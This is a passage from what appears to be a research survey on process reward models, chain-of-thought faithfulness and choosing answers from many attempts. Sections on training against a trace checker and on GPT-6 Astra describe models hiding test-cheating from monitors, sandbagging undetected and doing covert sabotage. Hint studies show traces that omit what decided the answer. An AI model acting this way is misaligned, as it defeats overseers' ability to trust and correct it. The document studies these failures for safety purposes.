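| Subtly altered statement | 71.2 | 75.2 | 82.1 |
| Contradiction between steps | 71.1 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 72.2 | 75.4 | 81.3 |
| False statement | 73.7 | 80.3 | 84.8 |
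| False statement made with confidence | 78.6 | 82.6 | 86.1 |

Both verifiers do best when a step contains something false. An omitted condition leaves no false sentence to detect, so the verifier has to infer what is missing. In a circular argument, every sentence can be true. Retraining helps only a little. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that training a smaller Qwen PRM on 12,000 pairs of examples raised its score on circular arguments from 55.0 to 59.3, but on redundancy only from 49.1 to 50.6.

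Verifiers score low on redundancy partly because a redundant step can be correct, and a PRM trained to recognise correct steps should accept it. ReasonEval-7B, a PRM that rates redundancy separately, scored 61.0 on this category at launch, more than ten points above the much larger Qwen PRM.

Some verifiers accept most steps, whether right or wrong. ReasonEval-7B approved 95.5% of PRMBench's correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o had a milder form of the same bias, approving 82.9% of the correct steps and catching 58.2% of the wrong ones.

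An example from PRMBench shows why labels need a clear definition of error. The problem is to compute the product of four terms of the form 1 + cos x. After a good start, the solution tries the formula for a *sum* of sines, which doesn't help with a product, and later drops the attempt. PRMBench marks every step in this detour as wrong, including one that correctly states the sum formula and another that correctly observes that the attempt didn't help. The first false calculation comes four steps after the detour begins. A verifier that judges only correctness would lose points for correctly accepting the true statements.

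### Traces that backtrack

Reasoning models often take detours like this one, and a verifier that reads only up to the current step may wrongly flag the detour as the first error. To judge each step, GPRM therefore receives the problem and the whole trace, including the later steps, along with its own verdicts on the earlier ones. It then writes an analysis of whether the step agrees with earlier steps, is valid in itself, helps solve the problem, and is supported by later steps.

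In an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a verifier that could not see later steps located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, put it at the wrong step in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. Showing it the later steps reduced wrong placements to 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the verifier no longer penalising detours. But to use later steps when judging an unfinished solution, the system must first have the generator complete it, which takes extra computation. The main benchmarks also contain few long traces with repeated backtracking, so they provide little evidence about how reliable any verifier is on the output of current reasoning models.

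The labels for such traces need their own rules. *AbductionBench* (2026) has a language model read the whole trace and report, for each step, whether a later step contradicts it without the trace ever resolving the conflict, and how many times the step explicitly corrects an earlier mistake and changes direction. Ruling out a hypothesis in the normal course of an argument doesn't count as a change of direction. In the earlier example of adding odd numbers, the trace first gave the count as 49 and then corrected it to 50. Under these rules, the miscount is not an unresolved contradiction, and the correction counts as one case of backtracking. Experts labelling a test set could mark the first error that the trace never corrects and record corrected mistakes separately. They would still have to look for errors that no later step contradicts, because the AbductionBench rule misses them.

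Traces in which a model takes actions are even harder to check. On a benchmark of failed attempts at household, shopping and research tasks, GPT-4.1 found the first wrong action in 28% of cases when simply asked to find it. The 14-billion-parameter GPRM found it in 54%, although its training data came from mathematics.

### Results outside mathematics

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) is the largest medical test. It contains 6,500 pairs of correct and flawed chains of clinical reasoning, with 14 types of planted error, such as overlooking a safety check, inventing a test result or considering too few possible diagnoses. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material. Two physicians who independently labelled a sample agreed on 84.7% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69. Labels this uncertain make small differences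 between verifiers hard to interpret.

GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 prompted models, at 75.4 on the PRMBench measure. Overall scores again hid large differences. Two medical models scored 57.7 and 57.9, but one located the first error in 47% of flawed chains and the other in 26%.

An 8-billion-parameter PRM trained on similar data reached 86.6 and located the first error in 89% of flawed chains. The same procedure produced the errors in its training and test sets, so part of its advantage may come from recognising patterns specific to that procedure. The PRM still failed to detect nearly half of the omitted prerequisites and about a third of the missing safety checks. Adding training examples of these errors raised detection by 7.4 and 20.2 percentage points, respectively. Having physicians review the training labels cut false alarms on sound chains from 5.6% to 2.1%.

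The medical PRM transferred to mathematics better than the mathematical PRMs transferred to medicine. Without further training, it outperformed six of nine mathematical PRMs on ProcessBench and on PRMBench, while the mathematical PRMs missed most clinical errors. This may be because medical reasoning shares some kinds of error with mathematics, such as contradictions, wrong numbers and unsupported conclusions, but training on mathematics doesn't teach a verifier to notice an overlooked allergy.

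Step verifiers differ widely in how well they carry over from mathematics to the natural sciences. Song and colleagues extended PRMBench to physics, chemistry and biology and concluded that process reward models (PRMs) did worse there, with the average score falling from 57.7 in mathematics to about 55 in chemistry and biology. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM's score rose from 68.2 in mathematics to 71.4 in chemistry and 73.7 in biology, while the score of Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM fell from 61.1 to about 48 in both.

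For code, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a PRM to judge the reasoning that leads to a test exposing a bug. On steps that people had checked, the PRM had 77.1% accuracy, 80.8% precision and 78.6% recall. If these figures treat correct steps as the positive class, it rejected 21% of correct steps and accepted about 25% of wrong ones. Assuming errors are independent across steps, it would then flag at least one step in 91% of ten-step traces that contain no mistakes. Such a verifier can still provide a useful training signal, but its flags would be of little use to a person reviewing whole traces.

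Law seems to have no public benchmark in which experts have marked where the reasoning first goes wrong. A verifier's good score in mathematics would be weak evidence that it works for law, where it would have to detect errors such as an overlooked exception or a precedent that no longer applies. A developer would need to have lawyers label reasoning traces from the system the verifier is meant to check.

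### Right answers reached by wrong steps

As the comparison of label sources showed, a PRM's success at choosing right answers is weak evidence that it can find bad steps. One reason is that a flawed solution can still end in the right answer, since two mistakes may cancel out or the generator may guess the answer after a failed derivation. One MedPRMBench chain includes a made-up blood test result, uses it in later steps, and still reaches the correct diagnosis.

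Solutions that reach the correct answer despite a wrong step become more common as problems get harder. In ProcessBench, annotators found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A perfect step verifier would reject about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers, and a test based on final answers would count each of these rejections as a mistake.

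Song and colleagues compared the two skills directly. Seven PRMs each chose among eight QwQ solutions per problem on MATH and OlympiadBench. Their average accuracies ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, while their PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score but chose right answers slightly more often than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, which had the highest. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.05, close to zero. The result shows that choosing among eight answers barely distinguishes verifiers that differ widely at judging steps. It doesn't prove that the skills are unrelated, because with only seven verifiers and such small differences in selection accuracy, chance could have determined much of the order.

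In their survey, Liu and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the mismatch, arguing that a verifier's accuracy at telling good reasoning from bad is a poor predictor of how well it works in practice. They recommend measures closer to actual use, such as best-of-N results. That advice fits a system that only has to submit the right final answer, but the verifier needs to find the first error if the system resumes from accepted steps, stores intermediate results or shows its reasoning to a physician.

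## When the written steps do not show how the answer was reached

Even a perfect step verifier checks only the text of a trace. It can establish that the written argument is *sound*, meaning that its steps are correct and support the answer, but not that the trace is *faithful*, meaning that the model used this argument to reach the answer. A model can reach an answer for one reason and write a sound argument for it based on a different reason.

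Suppose a bank's model reviews a loan application and writes that the applicant has a steady income but high debts and a short credit history, so the bank should refuse. Every statement is true and the conclusion is reasonable. But the model might have approved the same application from a different postcode. The postcode does not appear in the trace, so a step verifier finds no false sentence to reject.

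Soundness is enough when the steps allow only one conclusion. A complete proof, for example, establishes its theorem however the model arrived at it. In the loan case, the listed facts favour refusal but don't require it, so an unstated factor can decide the outcome. Faithfulness also matters when people read traces to find out whether a model is cheating on a task or what it will do next. For this they need *monitorability*, the term OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a trace can omit a great deal and still contain the signs a monitor looks for.

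### Planting a hint

Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they change something and see what happens to the answer and the trace. A hint test works like this:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to that option.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge relying on the hint.

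*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public parameters, using 498 questions. Hints added as text caused 10,276 answer switches, and 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. QwQ and OLMo-3.1-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

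The table shows the rates by type of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint. The last column comes from a looser method that accepts any trace containing certain keywords and sends the rest to three other language models.

| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, Sonnet's verdict | Acknowledged, looser method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
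| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained by unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the second row, the acknowledgement rate depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but Sonnet classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. The others could mention the opinion and then give what looked like an independent argument for the same option.

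The low rate in the first row may be partly noise. That hint changed only 11% of answers, and models sometimes change their answers between runs anyway. A chance switch to the hinted option counts as a failure to acknowledge the hint, even though the hint had no effect.

The wording of the hints matters too. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, using six kinds of hint devised by Chen and colleagues, who had reported 39% for the same model and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the gap for DeepSeek-R1 to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. These rates are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often traces are faithful in general.

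A verifier should at least read the trace, not just the explanation in the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The model mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the final answer in 55.4% of these cases, and did the reverse in only 0.5%. In 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither.

Hint tests are also easier for a step verifier than many real cases, such as the loan decision, where there is no mistake to find. The hinted option in these tests is always wrong, so a trace that argues for it without relying on the hint must contain a mistake or a gap that a good verifier could find.

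### Ordinary questions without hints

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces without planting anything in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times.

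For example, when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those traces, its reasoning was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument can look acceptable alone, but the model applied a different standard to each question.

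Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model tended towards yes or no on that type of question, and its answers to the less accurate question tended the same way. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. They estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, so differences between the lowest rates mean little.

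Reversing a question might also change which facts a model recalls, which would make the traces mistaken but not unfaithful. Two findings suggest this isn't the full explanation. In 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the argument changed without any biased change in the facts. The researchers could also partly predict the leaning from the model's internal state before it wrote any reasoning.

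Researchers found a different problem in answers to 215 questions from the Putnam competition. One question asked which whole numbers n give the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one example for n = 2 and saw it fail. It then claimed to have examined the constraints carefully and gave the correct answer, n = 1. In a new conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. A step verifier can catch such a leap without knowing how the model found the answer, because the written argument is unsound.

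Omissions are harder to catch than false reasons. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which changes details of ordinary prompts to see what affects a model's choices, describes traces that state no false reason but still don't let a reader predict what the model will do. Tools for inspecting a model's internal state didn't help in its tests on Qwen3-8B.

### Altering a step

A second kind of test changes the trace instead of the question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it without using those steps. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that answers in early studies often stayed the same after such changes.

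If a model can correct its own mistakes, an unchanged answer after someone edits a step is ambiguous. For example, if someone changes "there are 50 odd numbers" to "there are 49" and the final sum stays at 2,500, the model may not have used the written steps, or it may have used them and corrected the mistake.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining this test with step checking. A silent failure is a right answer with an invalid derivation. In the paper's example, someone buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. The trace computes 55 − 40 = 10, adds an unexplained "adjustment" of $5, and reports the correct profit of $15.

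Their score has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- P, whether the steps are valid
- S, whether the trace supports the answer and the answer changes as predicted when someone edits a key step
- C, how far 16 sampled attempts agree on the answer
- D, how similar the reasoning is among attempts that share the most common answer

The score is 100 × P^a × S^b × C^c × D^d, where the weights a to d add up to 1. With equal weights, a trace that scores 0.1 for validity and 0.9 on everything else gets 52, not the 70 an ordinary average would give, so strong agreement can't make up for a broken derivation.

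The paper specifies an experiment but reports no results, so nobody yet knows whether the score detects silent failures. Shukla and colleagues expect computing it to take 12 to 25 times as many tokens as a single answer. The system also gives no verdict unless at least two edits pass strict checks. If each edit has a 55% chance of passing and the system tries three, it would give no verdict 42.5% of the time. A model would also lose points under S for repairing edited steps.

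### Tasks that need the written work

Written steps should show more about how a model reached its answer when the model can't solve the task without them. The model that Cobbe and colleagues trained to answer directly solved far fewer school math problems than the one they trained to write out its steps, so on many of those problems the second model must have used the steps to do part of the calculation. When a model can add two numbers without writing anything down, any steps it does write may play no part in the answer.

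Limited evidence suggests that a model's written steps do not always show how it reached its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that models' steps were less faithful on easier versions of addition problems, and that smaller models often wrote more faithful steps than larger ones.

Models usually failed when asked to control what they wrote in their traces, for example by solving a genetics problem without writing the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (March 2026) reported tests of more than 13 models, with success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Success rates fell as tasks became harder and traces longer. Models seem less able to disguise a trace when they need it to work out the answer.

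Young found no consistent relationship between the length of a reasoning trace and its faithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly less faithful when its token budget rose from 1,024 to 64,000. With the smaller budget it often declined to answer for lack of information, but with the larger one it sometimes made up reasons for answering yes or no.

### Training a model to please the checker

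Unlike checking traces after training, using a checker's verdicts as a training reward changes how the model writes. The model can then earn the reward either by behaving better or by leaving out of its traces what the checker would flag.

Suppose a model is trained to write programs that pass a set of tests. It can solve the problem honestly, which works 30% of the time, or cheat by copying the expected outputs into the program, which always works. A checker reads the trace and cancels the reward if the model has written down a plan to cheat. The average reward is then 0.3 for trying to solve the problem honestly, 0 for cheating with a written plan, and 1 for cheating without mentioning it. Training therefore favours cheating that the model doesn't mention, and the checker can no longer detect it by reading the trace.

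The same can happen with a checker of mathematical steps. It happened when the generator scored by an ordinary PRM learned to write long, repetitive text.

The strength of this effect in practice is uncertain. OpenAI found that it had accidentally let automated graders score traces in some of the training of its recent models. It investigated and concluded that this had not damaged monitorability. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The case suggests that limited exposure does not necessarily ruin a model's traces, but it doesn't show that stronger or longer pressure would be safe.

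### GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, says Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six months earlier, OpenAI had presented its models' poor control over their traces as encouraging. Astra has more control over its traces and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The system card, which describes the tests in more detail, calls the decline "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

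OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This inference would fit the evidence on harder tasks, but it is OpenAI's own assessment.

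Lower monitorability also makes other measurements less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. On 9 September, OpenAI revised that section to emphasise that the count includes only reasoning that appears in the trace. The count could therefore fall because the model does less of this reasoning or because it leaves more of it out of the trace.

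Astra uses a looped architecture, which runs text through the same layers of the network repeatedly and so allows more computation between written tokens. A step verifier cannot check computation that is never written out as text. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

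### The case for rewarding sound steps

Leaving traces out of the reward also has a drawback. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, found that training on final answers alone can disconnect the trace from the answer. They first trained models to imitate traces in a fixed format, so that a program could extract each claim. In chess, the trace compares several moves and estimates each one's chance of winning, which a chess engine can check. They then continued training with a reward for either the answer alone or both the answer and the checked claims.

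The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chess and a small Qwen model on GSM8K school math problems. The last column shows how often the final answer matched the trace's conclusion. In chess, a match means the model chose the move rated highest in the trace.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Answer matches trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Imitation only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
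| Chess | Answer rewarded | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| Chess | Answer and claims rewarded | 54.5% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K | Imitation only | 44.6% | 82.1% |
| GSM8K | Answer rewarded | 76.0% | 62.1% |
| GSM8K | Answer and claims rewarded | 76.3% | 88.9% |

When training rewarded only the final answer, the Llama model's answer contradicted its own analysis in more than two-thirds of chess positions, compared with 28% for a Qwen model of similar size. Rewarding the claims in the analysis made the answers match it again without lowering accuracy. On GSM8K, this also raised the share of correct calculations from 65.8% to 90.5%.

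This reward is harder to exploit than a language model's assessment of a trace, because a program compares each claim with a known value. But the answer can agree with the trace even when the trace is not faithful. If a model chose its move first and then gave that move the highest rating, its answer would always match its trace. The method also checks only claims in its fixed format, so it would miss an unstated influence like the postcode.

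The results of Kim and colleagues therefore support rewarding steps that a program can check exactly, but not rewarding a trace because a judge finds nothing suspicious in it. Under the second approach, a model can earn as much by leaving bad behaviour out of the trace as by behaving well. A developer who rewards steps can repeat the hint test before and after training to see whether the model acknowledges hints less often, and can keep a separate monitor whose verdicts never affect the reward. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using traces to discount unreliable answers rather than to certify good ones. A visible flaw is a reason to reject an argument, but a trace with no visible flaw can still omit what decided the answer.

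## Choosing one answer from several complete attempts

A system that has made several complete attempts at a problem can discard those with visible flaws, but it still has to submit one answer. Majority voting picks the most common answer, and best-of-N picks the attempt with the highest verifier score. *Weighted voting*, which the T1 system uses, adds up the scores of the attempts that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. *Accept-or-reject selection* picks at random among the attempts that the verifier accepts.

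These rules can disagree. Suppose nine attempts at a problem produce three different answers.

| Answer | Attempts | Score of each attempt | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting chooses 12, weighted voting 15 and best-of-N 18. If the verifier accepts attempts that score above 0.5, accept-or-reject selection chooses 15 three times out of four and 18 otherwise.

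Majority voting needs no verifier, but the system must be able to tell when two answers are the same, which is difficult for proofs and programs. With more attempts, the vote converges on the generator's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Weighted voting converges on the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score. For example, a wrong answer that appears in 30% of attempts with an average score of 0.2 (a product of 0.06) beats the right answer if that appears in 5% of attempts with an average score of 0.9 (a product of 0.045).

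### Turning step scores into one score

Ranking whole solutions with a PRM requires a rule for combining the step scores. In this invented example, each of four common rules ranks a different solution first. The highest value in each column is in bold.

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | **0.85** | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
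| B | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.64** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.60, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.49 | **0.88** | 0.95 |
| D | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.77 | **0.99** |

If each score estimates the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product of the step scores estimates the probability that the whole solution is correct. But the product penalises long solutions, because every extra step with a score below 1 lowers it. The minimum penalises length less, because it depends only on the weakest step. The average can stay high despite a fatal error, and adding easy steps raises it.

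The final step's score suits PRMs that estimate value, because the value after that step already estimates whether the answer is right. Multiplying values makes little sense. In the earlier example of adding odd numbers, the product of the six values is about 0.05, although the final value is 1. The minimum and the product also penalise a trace for a mistake the model later corrects, which matters for reasoning models that backtrack. A developer can compare the rules on the labelled traces used to test the verifier.

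### The success formula

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves an exact formula for the probability of submitting a correct answer under accept-or-reject selection. Let p be the probability that one attempt is correct, t the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate.

1. An attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it with probability a = tp.
2. An attempt is wrong and the verifier accepts it with probability f(1 − p), so the verifier accepts any given attempt with probability s = a + f(1 − p).
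3. The verifier rejects all N attempts with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N.
4. An accepted attempt is correct with probability a/s, and choosing at random among accepted attempts does not change that probability.

Multiplying the last two results gives the success rate:

S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The formula assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent, and it counts submitting nothing as a failure. As N grows, the success rate approaches a/s, the *precision ceiling*.

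If p = 0.05, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then a = 0.045, s = 0.14 and the ceiling is 0.045/0.14, or 32%. The table compares this verifier with two improved versions.

| Attempts | Coverage | t = 0.9, f = 0.1 | t = 0.9, f = 0.05 | t = 1, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 16 | 56% | 29% | 38% | 32% |
| 64 | 96% | 32% | 49% | 34% |

At 64 attempts, the pool almost always contains a correct answer, but the system submits one less than a third of the time. Halving the false-accept rate raises the ceiling to 49%, while accepting every correct answer raises it only to about 34%. Rewriting the ceiling shows why:

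a/s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (f/t))

For a given generator and problem, the ceiling depends only on the ratio f/t. Halving f halves the ratio, while raising t from 0.9 to 1 reduces it by only a tenth. With p = 0.05 and t = 0.9, a ceiling of 90% requires a false-accept rate f of about 0.5%.

A system can reach the same ceiling by sampling until the verifier accepts an attempt. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that this takes 1/s attempts on average, or about seven in the example. They also show how the benefit depends on the difference between the true-accept and false-accept rates. In the notation used here, the ceiling exceeds the success rate of a single attempt by p(1 − p)(t − f)/s, so a verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often provides no benefit.

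However, t − f alone is not enough to rank verifiers. A lenient verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.5 has the same difference as a strict one with t = 0.4 and f = 0. At p = 0.05, the lenient verifier accepts an attempt after about two tries on average but has a ceiling of 9%, while the strict one has a ceiling of 100% but needs 50 tries on average.

A strict verifier can make results worse when there is only one attempt to check. In Iyengar's analysis of software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified, filtering a single attempt through a language-model verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The verifier rejected some correct repairs, and the system had nothing else to submit.

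### Early evidence of a ceiling

Selection also fell far behind coverage when Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempt 128 MATH problems 10,000 times each. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They chose answers by majority voting, and by best-of-N and weighted voting with a general reward model that scored whole solutions. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

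Correct solutions could still be recognisable despite the low success rate. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the right answer to school problems, including some problems the model rarely solved. More than 90% of these solutions had valid steps, so there was sound reasoning for a better verifier to identify.

Extra attempts helped much more when programs could test them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. But for 11.3% of the problems, the tests could give different results when run twice on the same code. In another programming benchmark, supposedly correct reference solutions to 35 of 122 problems failed the tests.

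The simple formula for coverage also overstates the benefit of extra attempts when problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar calculates that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem in Brown and colleagues' data 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but actual coverage is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Applying the formula to each problem separately and averaging the results accounts for these differences. Models also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding another model. In one comparison, mixing in Gemma-7B raised coverage by 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 if the models had failed independently.

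Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), examined how wrong answers that pass a check limit the gains from repeated attempts. They sampled programs from weaker and stronger models and used the original tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier. They then used longer, hidden test suites to find which passing programs were wrong. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the longer ones more often. For many weaker models, even the programs that passed were less accurate than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, and no number of attempts could close that gap.

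To account for the harm done by wrong programs, Stroebl and colleagues then gave the system 1 point for submitting a correct program, nothing for submitting none, and a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though attempts themselves lost no points. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts. If a wrong answer loses c points, submitting an answer raises the expected score only if it is correct with probability above c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4.

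Raising the limit on attempts can reduce average precision. The system accepts an answer to most easy problems within a few attempts, so the answers it adds later come mostly from hard problems, where accepted answers are more often wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. An accepted program is over 99% likely to be correct if the generator solves the problem 90% of the time, but only 17% likely if it solves the problem 1% of the time. The effect was weaker for some models, including Code Llama, and the study covered only programming tasks with human-written tests.

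### Stronger generators make more convincing mistakes

Iyengar reanalysed programs from 17 models on HumanEval, one of the benchmarks Stroebl and colleagues used, to see how false-accept rates vary with the model that wrote the programs. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. One probable reason is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtle enough for short test suites to miss.

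Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who instead found more false positives in weaker models. The two studies use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. If the tests accept every correct program, and the weak model is right 5% of the time and the strong model 90%, then at the two false-accept rates above, 22% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong. The strong model's figure would be only 3% because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though each is much more likely to pass.

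Adjusting the threshold can remove this effect for verifiers that give scores. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted a larger share of wrong MATH-500 answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to 9. A fixed test suite has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who switches to a stronger generator may need to write harder tests.

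### Judges that make the same mistakes

To reduce false accepts, a system can ask several judges about each attempt and accept it only if most approve. If a judge accepts each wrong answer 10% of the time and the calls are independent, a majority vote over nine calls accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 wrong answers. Actual judges make many of the same mistakes, so voting reduces false accepts by less than this.

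Iyengar measured this using verdicts that Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) published with *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. The verdicts came from eight language-model judges, which assessed answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500 and to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 were accepted as correct by at least six of the eight judges.

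Let T_k and F_k be the shares of right and wrong answers that a majority of k calls accepts. The precision ceiling depends on the ratio of false accepts to true accepts, so using k calls instead of one lowers the ceiling exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

Extra calls do harm when they raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer by a larger factor than the chance of accepting a right one.

This can happen because a majority vote amplifies the judges' tendency on each answer. In an example from the paper, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of passing a judge, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. With many calls, the majority accepts almost all of the first group and almost none of the second, or about 60% of wrong answers in total. If judges always accept 90% of right answers and always reject the other 10%, extra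 calls cannot increase the share of right answers accepted. For a generator that is right 40% of the time, the ceiling then falls from 56% to 50%.

Extra calls can help even when they raise the false-accept rate. If judges instead have a 60% chance of accepting each right answer, a majority vote over many calls accepts nearly all right answers. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the vote also accepts more wrong answers.

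In the real data, Iyengar sent each call to a randomly chosen judge and compared one call with a majority of nine.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | up 5% | down 25% |
| Right answers accepted | up 3% | up 7% |
| Average precision ceiling | about 72% in both cases | from 57% to 64% |
| Success with 4 to 64 attempts | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

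Nine calls helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500. Averages also hid differences between problems, since extra calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the MATH-500 problems but raised it on 86% of the GPQA questions. The eight judges were different models, so using different models as judges does not guarantee independent mistakes.

### Weighting many weak verifiers

Verifiers also differ in quality, so a simple majority or average gives poor ones too much influence. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 reward models and language-model judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On the same task, the best selected a right answer up to 37.5 percentage points more often than the worst. With enough labelled answers to set the weights, a weighted combination beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points. With labels for only 1% of the data, the weighted combinations lost about 20% of their accuracy on average.

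Their method, Weaver, estimates the weights with few labels by looking at how often verifiers agree. It converts scores into accept-or-reject verdicts, drops the least reliable verifiers and assumes that the rest err independently once one knows whether an answer is right. For two verifiers, this gives

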